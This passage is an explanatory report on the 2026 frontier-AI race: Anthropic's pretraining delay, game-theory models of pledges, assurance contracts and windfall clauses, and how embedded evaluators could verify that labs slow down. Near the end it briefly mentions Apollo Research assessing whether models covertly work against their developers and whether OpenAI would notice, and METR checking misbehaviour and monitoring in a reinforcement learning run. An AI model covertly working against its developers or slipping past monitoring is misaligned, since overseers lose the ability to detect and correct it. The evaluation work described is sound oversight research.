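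Under the second part of the announcement, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei described the wait as a first measure against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement.

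By a rough calculation, this two-week wait would slow a company's capability research by about 3 percent. This assumes that the company finishes a new frontier model every seven weeks, about the time between Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November, and that each new model would make research 10 percent faster. Researchers would have to use the previous model for two weeks in every seven, so they would lose 10 percent of their pace for two sevenths of the time. The loss would be larger if each model were a much better researcher than the last, which is the situation the wait is meant for.

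#### Whether rivals had reason to believe it

Rivals had no direct way to check the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

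There is some evidence against that suspicion. Anthropic had already stated in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved something. Another commenter on the LessWrong post considered moving researchers to safety work a sacrifice in itself. A company that only wanted to look careful would be less likely to give up its researchers' time.

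Other motives are still possible. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and they rose by about 7 percent after the announcement. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but MSCI was also adding the company to its global stock indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares. Anthropic was also under pressure from people who care about safety. Several prominent researchers had broken with it in recent months, and more than 100 protesters had gathered at its offices on the day of its market debut, according to Nolan. A delay that answers critics or protects trade secrets can still make the world safer, but rivals can infer less from it about what the company will do once those pressures ease.

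#### What rivals did by early December

The prospectus also means that rivals could have known about the delay from late October, so the period in which they might have reacted begins five weeks before the announcement. Google released Neon in those five weeks.

OpenAI published an essay by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist had presented the idea on 22 November, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, so it wasn't simply a reply to Anthropic. The essay didn't name anyone to check compliance, set a penalty for breaking the limits or announce a matching delay. No other leading developer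 had publicly announced one by 2 December.

Even if rivals do respond to restraint, a short delay should produce little visible response. In Gan's main case, reaching the end of the takeoff period six weeks late lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 percent, and rivals hardly react to so small a change. The lack of a visible response is therefore no evidence that they would also ignore a delay of a year.

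Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would halve a three-month lead, but it is short compared with the time he thinks safety work needs. In September he estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's six weeks total less than ten weeks across two companies.

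Another possible interpretation is that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI, which had already paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by the time Anthropic filed its prospectus. The commenter who praised Anthropic's transfer of researchers also noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn, and suspected that the leading American companies had become less worried about Chinese competitors catching up. If so, Anthropic could wait because its closest competitor had slowed down, just as a racing team in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes more care once its rival does. Amodei gave security and alignment as the main reasons and did not mention OpenAI's lost time among them. Still, this is the nearest thing in the record to one company's slowdown leading to another's.

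### The race to the top

Amodei's case for staying at the frontier, the Race to the Top, depends on rivals copying a careful company. In his November essay, he distinguishes this from trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The careful company shows that a responsible practice is feasible, and market forces then push its rivals to adopt it.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media, and adds that rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

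The evidence for the hiring effect comes from Amodei, who doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the effect believable but suggests that candidates may cite a practice because Anthropic values it and they want to fit in there. The employers they reject would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice. It would spread either way, but it might not last once those employers found out.

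This mechanism works best for practices that outsiders can see and that are much easier for a company to accept than losing a good researcher. Safety frameworks and access for evaluators fit this description, but slower development mostly doesn't, because a recruit can read a company's framework but can't easily tell whether the company waited six weeks longer than it otherwise would have. Customers may even push companies to speed up if they switch to whichever model works best, as Kavukcuoglu says they did.

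METR reported on 5 November, after spending time at Anthropic, that AI capability there on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Tech Trenches, METR attributed about 80 percent of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. If the estimate is roughly right, the company calling most loudly for a slower pace was itself speeding up until at least late October.

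#### Whether a careful leader also speeds up the race

Mowshowitz objects that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages other developers both to compete on safety and to build superintelligence faster. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, so spreading them is not worth the added speed. Amodei concedes the added speed but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

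Google's conduct in 2026 gives the objection some support. It moved its AI leadership to California to work faster and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google might have hurried just as much to catch OpenAI alone, but a strong model from a safety-minded company puts the same pressure on a rival as one from any other company.

The same two effects competed in the earlier example where three developers each added to the risk. Suppose instead that only the winner's conduct matters, and that the three have equal chances of getting there first. The commenter who defended Anthropic's delay illustrated the case for staying in the race by supposing that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the careful company develops it quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else does. The chances are then:

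| | Chance that AI goes well |
|---|---|
| The careful developer drops out | 60% |
| It stays, and its rivals don't change | 67% |
| It stays, and its example raises its rivals' chance to 65% | 70% |
| It stays, but the extra competition lowers its rivals' chance to 50% | 60% |

If the careful developer has no influence on anyone, staying in the race improves the odds of success by about 7 percentage points. That advantage disappears if the added competition lowers its rivals' chance of success by 10 points, or by less if the careful developer also has to cut corners to keep up. Nobody has measured how much a careful developer improves its rivals' practices or how much it makes them rush. The improvement probably looks larger than it is, because the spread of frameworks and evaluators is visible and any added haste is hard to see.

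A company's example also has less influence on people who doubt the company. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who praised Amodei's November essay but argued that Anthropic's lobbying is consistent with wanting to race with as little oversight as possible. Recruits and rivals who agree with him would have less reason to treat Anthropic's promises as a standard to meet.

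Mowshowitz also points out that a company doesn't have to lead to set an example. Amodei agrees that the Race to the Top still works to some extent from behind. A careful developer could therefore keep its models slightly behind the best ones. It would add less to the pressure on its rivals, and it could still publish its safety methods and compete for researchers. But it would have less influence over customers, and it would depend on the leader being careful enough.

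## Conditional pledges and deals that share the gains

A developer that doesn't want to rely on rivals following its example can make a *conditional pledge*, a promise of restraint that takes effect, or stays in effect, only if named rivals do the same. Without that condition, every party to a joint promise has a reason to break it.

### Why a plain pledge unravels

Suppose the three developers in Gan's main case all promise to follow the best common rule, a research share of 0.06 percent, but nobody enforces the promise. If they all keep it, the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent. If one of them instead quietly raises its research share to 5 percent, it finishes about three years before the others. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to 88 percent, and its expected payoff rises by about 70 percent, even though the probability of catastrophe rises to 19 percent.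 The two developers that kept the promise lose about half of their expected payoff.

Each developer can do this calculation before it signs, and can expect its rivals to do the same. At the promised speed, another month of delay removes a hazard of only 0.25 percent, while a developer choosing for itself would want that month to remove 8.25 percent. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt a common speed would not hold.

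However, the developers in his model choose one speed for the whole race, so none of them can punish a rival for cheating. A conditional pledge depends on that threat of punishment.

### Restraint backed by a return to racing

Suppose two developers play Table A, the prisoner's dilemma, period after period. Each pledges to be careful for as long as the other has always been careful, and to race for good once the other has raced. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next period. At δ = 0.9, a payoff next period counts for 90 percent of the same payoff now, either because the developer is impatient or because the race might end first. Its total payoffs are then:

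- from keeping the pledge: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- from breaking it now: 4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the pledge is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, which works out to

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5

The numerator is the one-off gain from racing against a careful rival, and the denominator is the drop in the developer's payoff once the rival starts racing too. At δ = 0.6, keeping the pledge yields 7.5 and breaking it yields 7, so the developer keeps it. At δ = 0.4, keeping the pledge yields 5 and breaking it yields about 5.3, so the developer breaks it.

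The threat is believable, because racing is the best response to a rival that is racing. But a developer still has to decide whether to adopt such a pledge in the first place, when its rival might simply race from the start. These are the total payoffs at δ = 0.6, with the developer's first:

| | Rival adopts the conditional pledge | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer adopts the conditional pledge** | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
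| **Developer always races** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is an assurance game like the one in Table B, with the same threshold. The developer should adopt the pledge if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. At δ = 0.9, it needs to be only about 11 percent sure, because one bad period matters little in a long race. Repetition therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, which is easier to solve, though the developers still have to solve it.

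### What breaks the threat

Retaliation deters a developer from breaking its pledge only if the developer would still have something to lose. Suppose breaking the pledge gives it a probability d of gaining a permanent lead and receiving 4 in every later period. The pledge holds only if δ is at least 0.5/(1 − d). If d is 30 percent, δ has to be at least 0.71. If d is 50 percent or more, the pledge fails however patient the developers are.

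A known final period has a similar effect. Both developers race in that period because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Real developers don't know when the race will end, but they may well think that recursive self-improvement would give the first company to achieve it a permanent lead. The closer they believe they are to that point, the less a threat of future racing will restrain them.

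The possibility that a new competitor will appear weakens the pledge even before one does. If the probability in each period that a newcomer appears and sets everyone racing again is c, the condition becomes δ(1 − c) ≥ 0.5. A pledge between developers with a δ of 0.55 holds if c is zero but fails if c is 10 percent, since 0.55 × 0.9 is just under 0.5. The developers could agree to ignore newcomers that are far behind, but they would then have to agree on what counts as far behind.

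False alarms enter the formula in the same way as newcomers. A rival's new model may look like a breach when it comes from work the rival did before the pledge. A sensitive trigger will sometimes end the agreement by mistake, while a lenient one lets cheats go unpunished. Slow detection gives cheats more periods at a payoff of 4. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had no usable trigger, so a signatory could hardly have identified a breach, let alone retaliated against one. The companies agreed to halt development if they could not keep risks below certain thresholds, but the agreement didn't define the thresholds, had no legal force, and did not cover competitors that had not signed, as Fortune (2024) pointed out.

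Carrying out the punishment is also dangerous for the developer that threatened it, because doing so adds to a risk that both sides share. After a breach, both would be better off forgiving it and starting again, but a rival that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its word.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

An *assurance contract* takes effect only when enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding sites do the same when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. A developer that signs such a contract runs no risk of being the only careful one, because it carries on as before until enough others have signed.

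The contract removes fear as a motive for racing but leaves greed. In Table B, removing fear is enough, because once both developers have signed, each gets 3 by keeping its word and 2.5 by breaking it. In Table A, a developer gets 4 by breaking its word, so the contract also needs a penalty of more than 1 or the threat of a return to racing. If somebody enforces the contract, signing is the better choice in both tables, since a developer that signs gets 3 if its rival signs and 2 if its rival doesn't, while one that refuses gets 2 either way.

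With three or more developers, the contract also has to specify how many must sign before it takes effect. A single holdout can block a contract that requires every signature, but if fewer are enough, each developer would prefer to be the one left out. In Gan's model, if a contract bound two of the three developers to the 0.06 percent research share, the third would be in the same position as the cheat in the earlier example and would get about 70 percent more than if it joined.

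Gan doesn't report results for such a partial contract, but his formulas imply that it would still lower the probability of catastrophe to below 20 percent, compared with 57 percent when only one developer holds back. With no close competitor, the third developer would do best with a research share of between 3 and 5 percent, far below the 50 percent of the original race. The two signatories would also be better off than in the original race. These results assume that the contract actually binds the signatories, that no fourth developer takes their place, and that they would accept an almost complete stop in capability research while a rival takes nearly all of the prize.

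#### Proposals and offers

The clearest proposal of this kind is for employees rather than companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an essay posted online, suggests a public pledge in which the numbers N and K are still to be chosen. If at least N employees of each leading AI company sign, every signatory stops working on more capable models for at least K months. They could take a holiday or do any other work. The essay proposes starting with a survey of which version, if any, employees would sign, and why others wouldn't. Because the pledge requires N people from each company, no company would lose its researchers while its rivals kept theirs. But the pledge can't stop a company from hiring replacements or giving more of the research to AI systems, which by 2026 were already doing a good part of it.

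According to Fortune (2026), the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. This request doesn't oblige any company to act if the common rules never come.

Companies' own statements are further from an assurance contract. A real offer would be a promise to delay the next training run by, say, six months if two named rivals signed the same commitment by a certain date. Amodei's call for industry-wide limits in September 2026 and OpenAI's proposal in November were invitations to negotiate, with no date, amount or list of parties. The closest is probably Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. This works like a contract that takes effect only if every competitor meets the condition, but the competitors have nothing to sign, and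 Anthropic decides for itself whether they have met it.

Lawfare describes a scheme in which a developer that finds a dangerous capability while testing a model stops work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause development of similar models. They all resume after dealing with the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. A formal version would carry much more antitrust risk than a company's decision to pause alone, which may be one reason companies have kept to general statements.

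### A pledge with a penalty for breaking it

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers can choose whether to sign a safety pledge but face a penalty if they sign and break it. It uses the race model from *To regulate or not*, in which two developers compete over many rounds. A developer that takes safety precautions pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. One that skips them moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of an accident that wipes out its own winnings. The first to finish wins a prize, which they split if they tie.

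In a short race, the prize is so large that the cost of safety and the income along the way hardly matter. The model compares average earnings per round, so finishing sooner is an advantage even when both players finish together. If two safe players earn 1 each on this measure, the other payoffs are as follows:

- two unsafe players earn s(1 − p) each
- an unsafe player earns 2s(1 − p) against a safe one, which earns nothing

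Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But players in this model tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than work out what is best. Safe play is more likely than unsafe play to take over the population if it would earn more on average when the population is split evenly between the two. That requires 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), so p has to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

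For an unsafe player that moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the two conditions divide short races into three zones:

| Accident probability p | Better for both players | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Private and common interests conflict only in races in the middle zone. At p = 0.6, two safe players earn 1 each and two unsafe players earn 0.6 each, while an unsafe player earns 1.2 against a safe one. These payoffs have the same order as those in Table A. Above p = 0.67, the order matches Table B, because an unsafe player earns less than 1 against a safe opponent. Unsafe play still spreads until p reaches 0.78, since it does better on average against a mixed population.

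The researchers also added players that start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. This strategy is a milder form of the threat to return to racing, and it made no difference in a short race. An unsafe opponent gains a lead in the first round and keeps it to the end, so the retaliation comes too late. In long races, where regular income matters more than the final prize, safe players and these conditional ones replaced unsafe ones when the risk was moderate. With more than two developers, the middle zone grew and the zone where safe play spreads without help shrank, because a single unsafe player can win the race.

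#### What the commitment adds

Han and colleagues then let the two players agree, before the race, to play safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. Players who refuse can take risks without penalty. If a player signs and then plays unsafe, either the other player or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows the violator down.

The most successful signers in the middle zone play safe with other signers, play unsafe against anyone who refuses, and punish cheats. At p = 0.6, ignoring the small deduction for making the agreement, they earn 1 against each other and 0.6 against a refuser. A refuser earns 0.6 against everyone. Refusing therefore never earns more than signing honestly, and signing spreads. A player that is safe with everybody would earn nothing against a refuser, so much of the signers' success comes from playing unsafe against those who refuse.

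The sanction targets players who sign a pledge in order to cheat. In one case studied by Han and colleagues, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest player's from 1 to 0.7, which puts the honest player ahead. In another case, punishment slows both players by 1, so the honest player stops while the cheat continues at 0.5. Han and colleagues found that some cheats then survived in the population. An institution can impose the sanction without slowing the honest player, and this produced similar results, although a weaker sanction had less effect in the middle zone.

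They compared this with punishing all unsafe play, even by players who had agreed to nothing. When punishment was strong and took little to impose, the universal penalty also suppressed risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where the model's players are better off taking risks. The voluntary system avoided this because players in that zone refused to sign. Nobody had to know in advance which zone the race was in, which helps when people disagree about the danger as much as they do with AI.

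But the freedom to refuse is harmless only if refusers endanger nobody outside the race. The model counts the players' earnings and leaves out the public. *To regulate or not* reports the same zones for short races when the players share the setback, but an accident that killed bystanders would change when taking risks is worthwhile for society. The commitment model also covers only two players, who can see each other's conduct. Among real companies, nobody yet has an accepted right to slow down a rival that breaks its word. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing pledges through legal contracts, damage to a cheater's reputation and, since developers may be in different countries, an international institution.

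### Giving part of the prize away

Other deals make winning matter less but leave developers free to choose their speed. Under a *windfall clause*, developers promise to give society a large part of any enormous profits they make from AI.

Gan's model gives an idea of how much this might help, although he didn't apply it to such a clause. In his main case, the prize makes up half of the industry's value. If the winner gave away two thirds of the prize, what remained would make up a quarter. Gan finds that with this smaller prize, racing developers would put about 8 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. The hazard reduction a developer demands for a month's delay would drop from 8.25 to 4.5 percent.

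It would drop further, to 3.25 percent, if the winner divided the same two thirds equally among all three developers, including itself. Each developer would have a more valuable business whether it won or lost, so less of its future would depend on the race. A clause that benefits rivals may therefore slow the race more than one that benefits the public, though it would be harder to defend politically.

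A windfall clause is hard to enforce because the winner has to pay when it is richest and perhaps most powerful, under a promise it made before it was either. Han and colleagues note that such a clause would need substantial legal machinery. It also covers only money, so it does little about developers who race to influence how the technology turns out, or because they think their rivals would handle it badly. And if only one developer signs, only that developer has less reason to hurry, so the results are as weak as those of unilateral restraint.

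### Promising to stop and help

OpenAI's 2018 charter addresses the fear of what a rival would do if it won. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

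If rivals believed this promise, the leader could slow down without being overtaken, because its closest rival would be helping it. The promise would correspond to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where halving the enmity between two teams removed the risk of disaster when neither team knew its own capability or the other's.

The condition that triggers OpenAI's pledge is hard to apply. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and is careful enough, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the rival doesn't qualify. The other part of the condition is no easier to apply when leading companies are only a few months apart, because several of them, including OpenAI, might have a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The pledge might also move the finish line earlier instead of ending the race. If the first developer to come close gets its rivals'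 help, developers have a reason to hurry to that earlier point.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper about competing states, describes a pact in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares technology in return. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing. Under the pact, the leader is sure to reach the decisive breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. Accidents are also less frequent because only one side is trying out new systems.

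This deal depends on the threat of racing, so the laggard has to be close enough for the threat to matter. In one of the paper's examples, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and if the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to race because it no longer needs the deal. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*. Raising the stakes can make agreement easier, since a leader with more to lose will share in return for safety at a larger lead. When they reduced the penalty for losing in this example from 4 to 1, the leader would not share at any lead. But if ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal.

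Paying the laggard in money can fail where sharing technology succeeds. A laggard that receives one large payment can take it and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader's advantage grows while the laggard does no research, until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing shortly before that point. The leader foresees that and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier payment, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology can avoid this because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race.

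Stafford and Trager also tested the pact when one side could not see what the other was doing. If the laggard could do research in secret, the pact still held in some cases, for instance when the breakthrough was far off or failures were likely or damaging. If the laggard couldn't see the leader's discoveries, the leader could hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. But an unlucky leader might have nothing new to share, and the laggard couldn't tell whether it was cheating.

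Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. States without nuclear weapons objected to a first draft that only restricted them, and won a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology in return for not building weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Security guarantees also contributed to this. In the studies Stafford and Trager cite, states that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, but states that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

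The same problem would be worse with AI, because a technique that improves today's products may also help build the next, more dangerous model. The pact also doesn't slow the leader. It removes one racer and some of the pressure, but the leader still has to choose to use the time for safety. The gap between the leading American companies in 2026 was probably fairly small, too. A company that is three months behind has little reason to accept permanent second place in exchange for discoveries it expects to make soon anyway.

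### Publishing everything at once

In the most far-reaching deal in these models, every developer would publish all its findings about capabilities as soon as it made them. No developer would then have a lead, because all of them would work from the same frontier and reach each stage together. In Gan's model, they would slow down as much as under the best common rule, although each would still choose for itself.

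Publication removes both causes of the race. Working faster no longer improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, because its rivals advance just as far. This eliminates the 7.5 percentage points that the contest adds to the hurdle for a month's delay. The hazard externality also disappears. When one of three developers does less research, it delays the common frontier by only a third as much as if all three did less. The developer's own loss from waiting and the industry's gain in safety both shrink to a third, so their ratio is the same as under a common rule. The developer's hurdle therefore falls to 0.25 percent.

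The result holds only if developers publish everything immediately. By Gan's formulas, a developer that withheld its findings for six months, and used that time to get six months ahead of two rivals it had been level with, would have a 44 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent. A developer could also publish only some of its work while running a private project that builds on everyone else's findings. It would then benefit fully from its rivals' openness and have a lead of its own, so developers would be tempted to break a pledge to publish just as they would a pledge to go slowly.

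Gan also points out that foreign rivals, which his model leaves out, could read the findings. People who want to misuse AI could read them too, and no agreement between developers would restrain those people. In practice, companies have been sharing less of their research. A company that delays a training run to protect the new model from theft, as Anthropic did in 2026, is unlikely to publish the methods for building the next one.

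## Checking that rivals keep their word

A developer that won't publish its methods can still let someone else inspect them. *Verification* means that someone other than the developer checks whether it is keeping a promise or following a rule. Conditional pledges depend on verification because a rival can retaliate only against a breach it can detect.

### What a checker would have to see

A pledge to slow down could limit how a developer trains models, divides its computing power or uses new models internally. It could also require certain safeguards.

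| What the pledge covers | Who could check it, and how | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Data-centre operators, from chip use and electricity; evaluators inside the company, from job schedules and saved versions of the model | The purpose of the work, if the checker sees only power use; a run split between several sites |
| Computing power for capability research | Evaluators inside the company, from records of which teams use which chips | Capability research under the label of product or safety work |
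| Internal use of new models | Evaluators inside the company, from access logs and interviews | Ideas that researchers pick up from a model during permitted work |
| Safeguards | Evaluators who attack the filters and security themselves | Weaknesses that nobody thinks of testing |

Large training runs are the easiest to detect because they keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, so Anthropic's promise to delay pretraining its next model until January 2027 is fairly easy to check. An evaluator with access to the company's job schedules could confirm that no such run had started. The same records would show whether Anthropic had just finished an earlier round of pretraining, as one commenter suspected. The evaluator would not have to reveal anything about the model.

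Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, which Punto Informatico calls a "speed limit", is harder to check. Access logs would show who used the model during those two weeks. But safety research is exempt, so the evaluator would have to judge whether each experiment was really about safety. A safety researcher might also notice something that later helps build a stronger model.

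Better algorithms are the hardest kind of progress to detect. An improvement may be a few lines of code that a researcher tested on a small number of chips and can easily remember. If a developer's methods became three times as efficient in a year, a training run could achieve what would have taken three times the computing power a year earlier, with no change in the records of chips and electricity. A developer could therefore obey a limit on training runs while collecting better methods, then jump ahead when the limit ended.

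### How soon a breach has to come to light

In the repeated version of Table A, a conditional pledge holds if δ, the weight a developer gives to the next period, is at least 0.5. That assumes the rival notices a breach after one period. If the rival needs L periods, the cheat receives 4 in each of them and 2 in every period afterwards. The total payoffs are then:

- from keeping the pledge: 3/(1 − δ)
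- from breaking it: 4(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + 2δ^L/(1 − δ)

Keeping the pledge is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ^L, which works out to

δ^L ≥ 0.5

With a monthly discount factor (δ) of 0.9, keeping the pledge yields 30. Breaking it yields 29.4 if the rival finds out after six months and 30.4 if it finds out after seven, so the threat of retaliation deters a breach only if the rival would discover it within six months. The limit rises to 13 months for more patient developers, with a δ of 0.95, and falls to three months at 0.8.

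The delay includes both the time between inspections and the time inspectors need to reach a conclusion, because a developer that knows the schedule can start cheating the day after an inspection. At δ = 0.9, inspections every three months with three months of analysis would be just fast enough, but inspections every six months with one month of analysis would be too slow.

Unannounced inspections can be less frequent. If a breach has the same probability a of being discovered each month, the pledge holds when a is at least (1 − δ)/δ, or about 11 percent for δ = 0.9. Inspectors who always recognise a breach would then need to visit only about once every nine months on average, as long as the developer did not know when to expect them. If they recognised only half of the breaches, they would need to visit twice as often.

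Faster progress leaves less time, because a cheat can gain more before anyone notices. Let h be the chance that each undetected month gives the cheat a permanent lead, so that it keeps receiving 4 even after its rival finds out. The condition becomes (δ(1 − h))^L ≥ 0.5. With δ = 0.9, this gives:

| Chance of a permanent lead in each hidden month | Longest delay that still deters a breach |
|---|---|
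| 0% | 6 months |
| 3% | 5 months |
| 10% | 3 months |
| 20% | 2 months |
| 45% or more | None |

Nobody knows h for real companies, but it should rise as AI systems take over more of the research. If progress doubles in speed, an inspection every six months has to cover as much new capability as a yearly one did before. At some point, periodic inspections are too infrequent, and someone has to monitor the companies continuously.

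Logs that a developer cannot alter can help detect very short breaches. A developer could break a 14-day promise between monthly inspections, but the logs would still show the breach. Deterrence then depends on how soon somebody reads them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay because they stay in the company. According to The Indian Express, under Amodei's September plan they would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. He also expected them to make voluntary agreements between companies easier to verify.

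Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

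Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the models) remain off limits. The first two exclusions hardly matter for a pledge on speed, but the third matters because a more efficient design can let a developer advance without using more computing power.

METR may publish what it finds about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic made concessions in negotiating these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted substantial control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

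Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the highest. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has this lowest level of access while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

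Anthropic said it can't make all its safety information public because some of it could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. But a rival would need compute and training information to check a pledge about development speed. An evaluator could in principle examine this information for the rival and report only a conclusion.

### OpenAI's matching promise

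Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models.

| Assessor | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions only |
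| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed; terms of the monitoring study still open |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

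Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the two plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. None of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. These limits could make broken promises harder to detect, because an employee who knows about one is unlikely to be an approved contact and may not want to speak if OpenAI is involved.

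Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

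OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. A rival that had matched its conduct to Altman's words in September would have been let down, but it would have found out by November, about two months later.

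None of the four assignments, as described, measures how fast OpenAI is developing its models or how much computing power it devotes to capability research. Apollo will look at models in internal use, but its aim is to find out whether they behave badly. Even if all the evaluators did excellent work, rivals would still not know whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to slow down.

### An attempt to measure speed

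METR came closer to that in its November study of Anthropic's pace, which began before the embedded access and was separate from it. Anthropic supplied METR with internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR found that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

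Outsiders could not easily have discovered from Anthropic's products that AI progress had sped up. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The data on unreleased models rule that out.

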